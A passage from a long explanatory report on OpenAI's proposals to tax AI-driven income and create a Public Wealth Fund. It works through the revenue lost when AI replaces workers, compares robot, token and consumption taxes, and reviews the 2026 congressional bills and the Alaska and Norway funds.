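OpenAI bases its case for new taxes on a warning that AI could move income from wages to profits and capital gains. This could "erode the tax base" that funds Social Security, Medicaid, food assistance and housing aid, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. Only Social Security has its own payroll tax, but the general revenue that funds the others also depends heavily on wages. The Congressional Budget Office had already projected in February 2026 that the trust fund for Social Security's retirement benefits would run out by 2032.

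The paper covers the remedy in one sentence, which lists four possible taxes: on capital gains, corporate income, "sustained AI-driven returns" and, more tentatively, automated labor.

### Four taxes and a credit

Higher taxes on capital gains "at the top" could mean raising the 20 percent rate, but a higher rate would not tax gains that investors never cash in. Dynan and colleagues put the effective tax rate on the capital gains of the richest fifth of households at about 9 percent, which roughly accounts for how long investors can wait before selling and for the rule that wipes out the taxable gain at death. Ending that rule would probably matter more for AI fortunes than changing the rate. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, recommends ending it, partly because officials would not have to value private assets or defend an untested reading of the Constitution.

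Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, had made a more definite proposal in March. Fortune (2026) reported that he would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. Khosla estimated that people making more than $10 million a year pay 40 percent of all capital gains tax. Under his plan, federal revenue would depend more on when a few very rich people chose to sell their assets.

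A practical advantage of the corporate income tax is that nobody has to decide what counts as AI. It also burdens new investment less than its 21 percent rate suggests. A company that buys $100 million of servers and deducts the full cost at once saves $21 million in tax, then pays 21 percent of whatever the servers earn. In effect, the government has paid 21 percent of the cost in exchange for 21 percent of the return, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing. Most of the revenue from such a tax comes from profits above the ordinary return on investment, which economists call rents. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a new investment that only just pays for itself is taxed at about 6 percent if it is in equipment, but about 21 percent if it is in buildings.

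A measure on "sustained AI-driven returns" would presumably target rents in the AI industry alone. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favor taxing rents heavily, because a company earning them would by definition have done the same thing for less money. But rents are hard to recognize. Suppose five AI labs each invest $10 billion, four of them fail, and the fifth takes in $55 billion. Together the labs earned only 10 percent on their money, even though the winner's $45 billion profit looks like a windfall. If the government took most of that profit and gave the losers nothing, investors would have good reason not to fund the next attempt.

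Taxes related to automated labor are the vaguest of the four ideas, and some coverage added details that OpenAI had left out. According to AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI would tax automated labor at the same rate as the workers it replaces. That resembles a suggestion Bill Gates made in 2017, but OpenAI's paper sets no rate for such a tax.

OpenAI compared its wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and retrain workers to existing tax credits for research and development. The US research credit generally covers only spending above a base amount, so that the government pays less for research that companies would have done anyway. A wage credit would need a similar base, perhaps the company's payroll in earlier years. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, suggests the possible size. Osmonbekov (2026)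 reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that it would refund 30 percent of the cost of training workers in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

### What the government loses when AI replaces a worker

Suppose a company replaces an employee earning $100,000 a year with $60,000 of AI services. Payroll tax falls from $15,300 to zero. The company had been spending $107,650 on the employee, including its half of the payroll tax but not benefits such as health insurance, so its profit rises by $47,650 and its corporate tax by about $10,000.

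The government also loses the employee's income tax, about $13,200 for a single person who takes the standard deduction in 2026. It collects about $3,800 from the AI vendor if 30 percent of the vendor's price is profit, but nothing if the vendor is losing money, as OpenAI was. The shareholders of both companies owe about $4,700 in tax on the remaining profit, at the 9 percent effective rate that Dynan and colleagues use.

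| Federal tax on the same work | Employee | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $15,300 | $0 |
| Employee's income tax | $13,200 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the employer's extra profit | $0 | $10,000 |
| Corporate tax on the vendor's profit | $0 | $3,800 |
| Shareholders' tax | $0 | $4,700 |
| Total | $28,500 | $18,500 |

The government collects about $10,000 less, or roughly a third of what it collected before. The corporate rate would have to rise to about 38 percent to close the gap. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, similarly concluded that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. It also found that losing highly paid jobs would reduce revenue the most, because those workers pay so much of the income tax.

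The example assumes that the savings become profit. Price and Suresh also considered a world in which many vendors offer AI at close to cost, so companies undercut each other's prices. The employer might then have to pass its entire $47,650 saving on to customers, leaving hardly any profit to tax. The customers would be better off, but neither a corporate tax nor a capital gains tax would raise money from their gain.

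If the employee finds a new job paying about $45,000, the payroll and income tax on it would make up the missing $10,000, based on the figures in the table. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues similarly that the economy's overall tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically and for many years, and that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market for good. That is a reasonable reply to the broadest version of OpenAI's warning, but programs that rely on payroll tax would still lose revenue. A $45,000 job yields about $6,900 of payroll tax, less than half the original $15,300. Finding new jobs also takes time, and Price and Suresh estimate that the loss of revenue would resemble a recession's even if displaced workers found positions with similar pay.

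The example also suggests that modest retraining credits would save few jobs. After corporate tax, the company gains about $37,600 a year by replacing the employee. A $2,500 credit for keeping and training that person would rarely change the decision, though it might where AI is only slightly cheaper than the employee.

Dynan and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole budget. In their harshest scenario, they assume that capital owners in the richest fifth of households receive all the extra income and pay 15 percent tax on it. They got that rate by averaging 10 percent on new investments with 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits, then lowering the result to allow for evasion. Households in the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent on their income overall. Taxing the extra income at that rate would leave federal debt after 30 years 94 percentage points of GDP lower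 than it would be without the extra growth, compared with 49 points lower at 15 percent.

The low tax on capital therefore adds debt equal to 45 percent of GDP. But debt still ends up lower than it would without the additional AI growth, mainly because the economy is 35 percent larger and the economists assume that spending grows less than the economy does.

### Do taxes already favor machines?

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that it does. They estimated the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and the rate on equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. They were especially worried about automation that barely improves on the workers it replaces and is profitable only because of this difference in tax rates.

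The employee in the example costs the company $107,650 but takes home about $79,200. If that is the least the employee would accept for the job, and AI could do it for $90,000, the company would save $17,650 by switching. But it would use $90,000 of chips, electricity and engineering to replace work that the employee would have done for $79,200. Without taxes, the company would have kept the employee.

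But if AI costs $60,000, it is the cheaper way to do the job with or without taxes. The tax advantage changes which option is cheaper only when AI costs between about $79,000 and $108,000. If AI services keep getting cheaper, their cost will fall below that range for more of the jobs they replace, and correcting the tax code will save fewer of those jobs.

Acemoglu and his colleagues would rather cut taxes on labor and raise taxes on capital than tax automation, which they favor only if the government cannot make those larger changes. They estimated that the best combination of labor and capital taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent and labor's share of income by about 0.8 percentage points. OpenAI's combination of higher capital taxes and wage-linked credits is broadly in line with their advice, although OpenAI does not suggest cutting the payroll tax in its sentence on taxes.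 Dynan and colleagues say abolishing that tax would make employing people roughly 15 percent cheaper, but they warn that paying for Social Security and Medicare from general revenue would weaken the idea that workers have earned their benefits.

### The case for and against a robot tax

Gates popularized the robot tax in an interview in February 2017. He argued that if a robot takes over a factory job that pays $50,000, the government should tax the robot at a similar level to the worker. The European Parliament rejected a proposal for such a tax the same month. That August, South Korea announced that it would reduce its tax credit for investment in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. This only made a subsidy smaller, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. Gates returned to the subject in August 2026, when he called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens,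 the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. He complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as quoted by Osmonbekov.

The classic objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that under certain conditions a government should tax what people consume and not the inputs businesses use to produce it. With an 80 percent tax on AI services, the $60,000 service would cost $108,000, slightly more than the employee, so the company would keep the employee and the tax would raise nothing. Work that $60,000 of computing could do would instead take $79,200 worth of someone's effort. If the company automated, the $19,200 difference would be available to compensate the employee, possibly with some left over for everyone else.

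This argument depends on the compensation reaching the people who lose. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed a government with a full set of other taxes, but a real tax office can see how much people earn, not how easily a machine could replace them. A robot tax can help indirectly by supporting the wages of the workers most at risk. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that taxing robots makes sense while the current generation of routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, is still working. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose other work.

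Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) estimates the best tax on robots at 1 to 3.7 percent of their value, based on evidence of how industrial robots had affected high and low wages. It also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

A 3.7 percent tax on the $60,000 of AI services would raise about $2,200, too little to replace the payroll tax. Costinot and Werning were calculating how much a tax could usefully limit the harm to lower-paid workers, not how to fund Social Security. Their evidence also comes from factory robots, so it is a weak guide to AI that does office work.

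Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have defended robot taxes as a way to influence what engineers build. As Korinek and Lockwood summarize the argument, a tax on technology that replaces workers gives companies a reason to develop tools that make workers more productive. The tax stops working once AI has made most labor nearly worthless, because such tools are no longer worth building. If that is right, governments should introduce the tax early or not at all.

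### Taxing consumption instead

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a tax that OpenAI's sentence does not mention. They expect taxes on work to become inadequate if AI takes over most of production, and they derive a limit on how much such taxes can raise. If labor's share of income is *s*, and *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay, the most that a tax on labor can collect, as a share of output, is

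*s* / (1 + *e* × *s*).

With *e* at 0.5, that is 46 percent of output when labor receives 60 percent of income, 26 percent when it receives 30 percent, and under 10 percent when it receives 10 percent. American governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP, so on these assumptions, no tax on labor could pay for government at its current size relative to the economy once labor's share fell below about 29 percent. The business sector's labor share was 52.8 percent in mid-2026, so this concern applies to a much more automated economy. By then, output might also be large enough that a smaller share of it would still be a great deal of money.

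A consumption tax applies to money from any source when someone spends it. Suppose the rate is 25 percent and a woman has $125,000. She can buy $100,000 of goods and pay $25,000 of tax, so the tax takes a fifth of her money. If she first invests the money and doubles it, she can buy $200,000 of goods instead of $250,000, and the tax still takes a fifth. A yearly tax on investment returns, by contrast, takes a larger share the longer she saves. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. They calculate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes. In their model, the government returns the money to everyone in equal payments, which makes the system progressive.

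They therefore propose nearly the opposite of a tax on automated labor. They would tax a household's chatbot subscription but exempt AI services that a company uses in its business. There would be no special tax on the AI that replaced the $100,000 employee. The government would instead collect tax when the company's owners spent their extra profit, or when its customers spent what they saved from lower prices.

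Under a consumption tax, people who already have savings would pay more than they expected, including retirees who paid income tax on the same money when they earned it. Dynan and colleagues see an advantage in this for a government that acts late. If AI has already made some people extraordinarily rich, the tax can still reach any of that wealth they have not yet spent.

However, owners who reinvest almost everything would pay very little. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which AI systems, or a few people who own them, control most of the capital and reinvest nearly all the returns in more AI. Only then would they make a direct tax on capital the main source of revenue. Taxing more now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4 percent a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. It rises to about 11 percent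 if the AI sector grows fast and the model uses different assumptions about how people weigh present and future consumption. The model is too simple for these figures to serve as recommended rates, but it shows why Korinek and Lockwood can oppose a tax on computing power now and support one later.

### Definitions, prices and borders

A factory owner can count robots, but automated labor in software is much harder to measure. The same AI subscription might do half of one person's job, help a colleague work faster and complete a task that nobody did before. To tax only the replaced labor, officials would have to estimate how many people the company would otherwise have employed. A company could reduce its tax bill by not hiring in the first place, and a new company that started with three founders and a thousand AI agents would have replaced nobody. Payroll records of young workers suggest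 that employers have so far adjusted to AI by hiring less.

The alternative is to tax something that companies already record. Representative Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, favors tokens because AI companies already count them to bill their large customers. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much work AI has done, since one model may use ten times as many as another to answer the same question. Taxing the price of the tokens is fairer, but the tax would still apply both to an AI that helps a nurse write up notes and to one that replaces a clerk. A company that sells office software with built-in AI would also have to decide how much of the price was for the AI. Dynan and colleagues call it a "daunting challenge" to define an AI company or work out which of a company's profits come from AI.

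The company that pays a token tax to the government may not bear its cost. If several vendors offer similar models at close to cost, they will have to add the tax to their prices, and their business customers will probably pass some of it on to consumers. A vendor with a much better model than its rivals could absorb more of the tax from its profits. The tax could therefore cost households more in a competitive AI industry than in one with a dominant firm.

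Companies can also easily move profits abroad. A US technology company can transfer its software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, pay that subsidiary to use them, and deduct the payments from its US profits. Price and Suresh recommend closing off such arrangements as part of any shift toward corporate taxes. A tax on sales to American customers is harder to avoid because a company cannot relocate its customers.

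Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, raised a related objection in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He argued that if the United States taxes AI, development will slow or move elsewhere, and he would rather have decisions about the technology made in America than in China. This is a serious objection to a tax on computing power, since companies can build data centers abroad. It applies less to a tax on AI sold in the United States, which foreign vendors could owe too, but that tax would make American businesses pay more for AI than their foreign competitors do.

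### Tax bills in Congress

The bill closest to a tax on automated labor is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced on August 6. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

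The bill treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differently because there may be no vendor to tax. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that uses such a model would pay only if it does so to reduce its workforce costs. For these models, the government would again have to determine whether AI had replaced workers.

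Casar also said the tax would help offset the tax break companies get for automating a job, but the starting rates would offset only a little of it. The table applies several rates to the $60,000 of AI services in the example, before any effect on prices or profits. The 10 percent rate comes from Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, who said his company would be willing to pay a token tax at that level.

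| Tax on AI services | Rate | Revenue from $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Business use under Korinek and Lockwood's approach | 0% | $0 |
| Costinot and Werning's range for robots | 1–3.7% | $600–$2,200 |
| Casar's bill, with unemployment at 5% or less | 3% | $1,800 |
| Weinberg's offer | 10% | $6,000 |
| Rate that makes up the total loss of federal revenue | 17% | $10,000 |
| Rate that matches the lost payroll tax | 25.5% | $15,300 |

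Even at the highest of these rates, AI would cost about $32,000 less than the employee, so the tax would raise money without saving the job. At 3 percent, OpenAI would have owed at most about $720 million a year, based on its spring revenue of $2 billion a month.

Linking the rate to unemployment makes sense if people who lose jobs to AI look for new ones. But a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax. And people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, most of the people who stop working also stop looking, so the tax would not respond to much of the job loss.

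Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, on September 24 (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). It would create three new taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The excess-profits tax is the closest proposal in Congress to OpenAI's measure on sustained AI-driven returns. The taxes would pay for job programs and higher unemployment benefits through a fund that would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise, and the bill had no co-sponsors the day after its introduction, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). In June, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a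 one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares.

Other Democrats have proposed taxes on data centers. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, and Senator Ron Wyden proposed changing how the government taxes the centers and adding a new excise tax on them. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing business inputs applies directly to these proposals, although an energy tax might also have an environmental rationale.

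Few Republicans have shown interest. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, told Roll Call that the push to tax them was "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank that later won one of OpenAI's grants, argued in the same article that the worst predictions about jobs had not come true. He recommended reforms that would be worthwhile whatever AI does to the economy.

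The AI companies' positions are less clear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Altman said in late May, seven weeks after OpenAI published its paper, that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked in late summer whether they supported the AI taxes then before Congress. None of the tax bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

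## The Public Wealth Fund: how it could be built

OpenAI suggested that the public could own part of the businesses that profit from AI through a Public Wealth Fund, whereas taxes would take a share of the profits after companies earn them or investors cash them in. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It could invest in "diversified, long-term assets" in both AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

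OpenAI did not specify the fund's size or funding, who would govern it, whether children would receive payments, or whether people could sell their stake. Its description would fit a fund paying everyone $5 a year or one paying $1,000.

### How much money it would need

The amount a fund can pay each person depends on three numbers:

annual payment = fund value × payout rate ÷ population

The payout rate is the share of the fund that the government spends each year. The fund keeps its purchasing power as long as this rate is no higher than its average return after inflation. To pay 340 million Americans $1,000 each a year at a payout rate of 4 percent, the fund would need $8.5 trillion, ten times what investors thought OpenAI was worth in March 2026. The payments would cost $340 billion a year, about three-quarters of what the corporate income tax raises.

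The payout rate makes a big difference. Norway's government lowered the annual return it expects from its fund, after inflation, from 4 percent to 3 percent in its 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Alaska spends up to 5 percent.

| Yearly payment per person | Fund needed at 3% | At 4% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $11.3 trillion | $8.5 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
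| $12,000 | $136 trillion | $102 trillion | $82 trillion |

Participants in the OpenResearch study received the larger payment. In 2021 Altman valued all US companies and private land at a combined $80 trillion, so even a fund that owned all of them could not have paid that amount at these rates. A public fund could supplement people's wages, but it could not replace them unless AI made the economy several times larger.

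### Where the money could come from

A gift of shares would be the cheapest way for taxpayers to finance the fund. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reported that OpenAI later discussed donating up to 5 percent of itself to the government. At the spring valuation, that stake was worth about $43 billion, enough to pay each American $5 a year. Even owning all of OpenAI would let the fund pay each American only about $100 a year. Because OpenAI is losing money, it is unlikely to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares before it could pay anyone.

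Taxes could raise much more, including the yearly tax paid in shares that Altman proposed in 2021. But filling a fund takes time. Suppose a new tax raises $340 billion a year. The government could immediately start paying everyone $1,000 a year. If it saved the money instead and earned 4 percent after inflation, the fund would reach $8.5 trillion in about 18 years, and could then make the same payments without the tax. People who lost their jobs in the meantime would get nothing from the fund, which is a serious drawback for a policy meant to help with a transition that OpenAI says has already begun.

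The government could also borrow to invest, which would fill the fund at once. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 2 percent after inflation and earned 5 percent on shares, it would gain $30 billion a year, or $88 per person. Paying each person $1,000 a year would require borrowing more than $11 trillion, and if share prices halved, taxpayers would still owe the full amount. Because the federal deficit is nearly $2 trillion, any money that Congress puts into a fund without raising taxes or cutting spending is also borrowed.

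Alaska's fund relies on royalties. The state's constitution requires at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Alaska can charge royalties because it owns the oil. The federal government does not own AI models, but it could charge for things it controls, such as federal land for data centers. A 10 percent royalty on OpenAI's revenue, at its spring rate, would raise $2.4 billion a year, or $7 per American. OpenAI would owe the royalty even while making a loss.

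The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has since considered a more flexible arrangement. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that contributions to a fund, or the dividends it pays, could change with indicators such as the labor share or extraordinary returns. The fund would then take in more when AI's owners made unusually large gains, and little or nothing if there were no AI boom.

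### What the fund would own and who would vote

OpenAI's preference for a fund that holds a wide range of companies is sensible because nobody knows who will keep the profits from AI. If competition keeps AI cheap, the gains may go to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use it, and a fund that held only AI developers would miss them. But even a broad fund would gain nothing from savings that competition forces businesses to pass on to customers.

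Norway has a broadly similar fund, which started investing the country's oil and gas revenue abroad in the 1990s. The Star's *Norway’s US$1.8 trillion NBIM trails benchmark* (2024) describes it as "largely an index tracker", meaning that it mostly buys whatever is on a standard list of the world's publicly traded companies. At the end of 2025, the fund had 71.3 percent of its money in shares, 26.5 percent in bonds and the rest in property and renewable energy, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs it.

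An American fund that bought only listed shares would own a little of OpenAI through Microsoft, but it could not own OpenAI shares directly until the company went public. Alaska's fund aims to keep 18 percent of its money in private equity, so it has more freedom to buy into companies before they list, but unlisted shares are harder to value and sell.

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), Norway's parliament approves the decisions that most affect the fund's risk and return, while its managers choose the investments. The finance ministry sets the benchmark index and the limits on risk. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires at least 60 percent of the share portfolio to overlap with that index. The managers can depart from the index to some extent, but they can't concentrate the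 fund in one industry.

Norway also bars its fund from holding more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any listed company. The fund holds far less, an average of 1.5 percent of all listed companies worldwide, according to Hiru News' *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights*. An $8.5 trillion fund with the same mix of investments would own about 5 percent of each company, and more if it bought only American ones. It would then be one of the largest shareholders in almost every big American business.

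An independent board could cast those votes, or the fund could pass them on to citizens, most of whom would probably ignore them. Non-voting shares would keep politicians out of company decisions, but the public would give up one of its few sources of influence over AI developers. That influence may be small anyway. Norway's fund has complained about special classes of shares that leave founders in control, and at OpenAI the Foundation appoints every director, so an ordinary shareholder has no say in who runs the company.

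### Alaska pays cash and Norway pays for services

Alaska and Norway use their funds very differently. The table's per-resident amounts assume populations of 740,000 for Alaska and 5.6 million for Norway. The dollar figures for Norway use the exchange rate implied by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global |
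|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least 25% of state mineral royalties and similar income | The state's net revenue from oil and gas |
| Value | $91.9 billion (June 2026) | 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.45 trillion (September 2026) |
| Value per resident | $124,000 | $440,000 |
| Spending rule | Up to 5% of average value over five years | About 3% of value, averaged over time |
| Current yearly spending | $4.0 billion, or $5,400 per resident | 579 billion kroner, or $11,500 per resident |
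| Cash payment per resident | $1,200 in 2026 | None |

The values come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) and NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Norway's spending figure is from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026).

Alaska bases each year's spending on the fund's past values. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the amount available was 5 percent of the fund's average value at the end of fiscal years 2021 through 2025. That average was $79.9 billion, which made $4.0 billion available. Averaging spreads the effect of a crash over five years. If a fund whose value had been steady lost 35 percent and did not recover, the amount available would fall by 7 percent when the first bad year entered the average, and by the full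 35 percent only after five years.

Most of the $4.0 billion pays for state services. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 dividend as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Dividends would total less than $900 million even if every resident received one.

Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, so its effects on work can be studied over a much longer period than those of any cash experiment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), they found no effect on the share of people employed, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while residents' spending created jobs for others. The OpenResearch study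 was too small to detect that kind of job creation. But Alaska's dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so the result is limited evidence about payments large enough to live on.

Norway's government puts the money into its general budget. Spending from the fund in 2026 amounts to 12.6 percent of the economy outside oil and gas. A resident who needs hospital care or a university place may get much more than $11,500 in benefits in a year, and a healthy, childless worker less. Public services therefore direct the money to people's needs, which equal payments do not. They suit a country whose voters trust the government to spend the money, but they are much harder to recognize as a personal stake in AI.

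### Universal basic capital

Nathan Gardels and the investor Nicolas Berggruen, co-founders of the Berggruen Institute, favor giving people assets. They call this universal basic capital, to distinguish it from universal basic income. In his article on OpenAI's paper, Gardels suggests combining Altman's levy in shares with a savings and investment account for every citizen. He points out that the richest 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, and wants everyone else to benefit from compound growth too.

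If the government put $1,000 a year into a person's account and the investments earned 4 percent after inflation, the account would hold about $56,000 after 30 years. If it paid the money in cash each year instead, the person would receive $30,000 and probably spend most of it, judging by the OpenResearch study, in which net worth hardly changed. The account is clearly better at making people owners, but it is a poor safety net, since a worker laid off after three years would have only about $3,100 in it.

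The rules on withdrawals would be difficult to set. If people can take money out whenever they like, those with low incomes will often have to, and ownership will become unequal again. If they have to wait until retirement, the account won't help them if they lose their job to AI at 45. A compromise might allow withdrawals after a layoff or for training.

The United States already has a small program like this. Under the tax law of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028, to be invested in funds that track American shares. If it earns 4 percent a year after inflation, the deposit would roughly double by the child's 18th birthday. The accounts show that the idea can win Republican votes, but they don't cover adults whose jobs are at risk now.

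### Is AI like oil?

Alaska and Norway knew they owned valuable oil before they set up their funds. Oil deposits can't be moved, and a state can charge for the oil whether or not a particular oil company does well. AI companies can move some of their profits abroad, and those profits may not last. OpenAI expected to lose roughly $14 billion in 2026 and had committed more than $1.4 trillion to data centers, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, which also warned that competition could turn AI models into a commodity.

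This is a strong argument against relying on a royalty or a few donated stakes. It is weaker against a broad fund, which can profit from companies that use cheap AI even if the companies that develop it never do well. The original source of money also matters less as a fund matures. In its latest fiscal year, Alaska's fund received $535 million in mineral royalties and earned $10.1 billion on its investments. But it started with a deposit of $734,000 and took 50 years to reach that point, and in its early decades an American fund would depend almost entirely on what Congress or the companies put in.

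### What a crash in AI shares would do

Norway's fund has modeled an "AI correction" in which companies' huge investments fail to make the economy more productive. Shares fall by 53 percent and the whole fund by 35 percent, according to Ground News' *Norway's $2.2T Sovereign Fund Models AI Correction Crashing Nvidia, Broadcom* (2026). The fund falls less because only 71.3 percent of it is in shares, so their fall takes about 38 percent off its value, and a 10 percent rise in bonds recovers nearly 3 points. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, warned in August that a massive loss was "not completely improbable", as quoted in DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). A fund invested mainly in AI developers would presumably lose more than 53 percent.

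There is still a good case for holding AI shares. A worker whose job AI could take stands to lose if the technology succeeds, so a fund that gains when it succeeds works like insurance for that worker. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but the worker is more likely to keep the job. The insurance fails if AI replaces many workers and competition destroys AI companies' profits, or if the end of the boom causes a recession in which people lose both their jobs and part of their payment from the fund.

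Avoiding AI shares can also reduce returns. Alaska's fund earned 9.58 percent a year over the three years to December 2025, compared with 13.83 percent for a simple index portfolio, so a dollar grew to $1.32 instead of $1.47. The fund's chief investment officer, Marcus Frampton, blamed its weaker recent results mainly on holding relatively few "expensive software and technology stocks". A fund meant to share the gains from AI would struggle to justify that caution, even if it might look wise after a crash.

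### Would an index fund do as well?

Anyone with savings can already buy an index fund that includes Microsoft, Nvidia and most of the companies likely to adopt AI. For those people, a public fund adds little beyond the money the government puts into it. The case for a public fund rests on people who have no savings to invest, who would need the government to provide the shares even if it had no skill at picking them.

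The evidence for active management is mixed. Over ten years, Alaska's fund earned 9.02 percent a year, about a percentage point more than its simple index portfolio, despite poor recent results. Norway's fund fell 0.28 percentage points short of its benchmark in 2025 and beat it by 0.22 in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). It has also beaten the benchmark over its lifetime. For a fund of $8.5 trillion, every extra 0.1 percent spent on managers would cost $8.5 billion a year, or $25 for each American. An index fund would be a reasonable default, and would leave politicians fewer decisions to influence.

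### Can politicians leave it alone?

Alaska's experience shows that a formula may not protect the payments. The state calculated the dividend by formula until 2016, when lawmakers facing a budget crisis began to set it themselves. The formula is still in the law, but legislators ignore it, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire. The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest dividend ever when adjusted for inflation, the Juneau Independent (2026) reported.

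Cutting an equal payment hits people with low and middle incomes hardest. Brad Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, calculates that, as a share of income, they cost middle-income households two and a half times as much as the top 20 percent. In *Once you see the math on this, you can’t unsee it* (2026), Keithley compares the cuts with a flat tax, which would spread the burden more evenly.

The principal has been safer, because Alaska's constitution lets legislators spend only the earnings. But they can still let inflation erode the principal's value. In the last fiscal year, they did not approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have offset inflation.

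Alaska's 5 percent draw adds to the strain because it is sustainable only if the fund earns an average of 5 percent plus inflation, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. The fund met that target over the ten years to December 2025, but over the last five it earned 7.92 percent a year, short of the 9.47 percent target.

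Norway has kept to its rule much better, with planned spending of 2.7 percent of the fund in 2026. The fund has grown so much that the government could increase its spending from 531 billion kroner in 2025 to 579 billion in 2026, in constant prices, and still stay under 3 percent. An American fund would start small, in a country with large deficits, and Congress can repeal any spending rule it passes. A constitutional amendment would be more secure but needs the approval of 38 states.

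Norway also limits political steering by keeping all the fund's investments abroad, so a minister can't use it to rescue a local employer or reward a friendly company. The United States could not copy that rule, because many of the companies whose growth OpenAI wants citizens to share are American. The government also regulates those companies and buys their products. Tracking an index and capping each holding would offer some protection. These measures would do little if the fund began with a large donated stake in one or two AI companies, unless it had to sell most of those shares and invest the money more widely.

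## The four-day week and what AI has done to workloads

A public wealth fund might take decades to pay people much, but an employer that saves money with AI could share the savings with its staff within months. OpenAI calls this an efficiency dividend. Employers, not the government, would provide it through shorter hours, higher pay or better benefits.

### What OpenAI asked of employers

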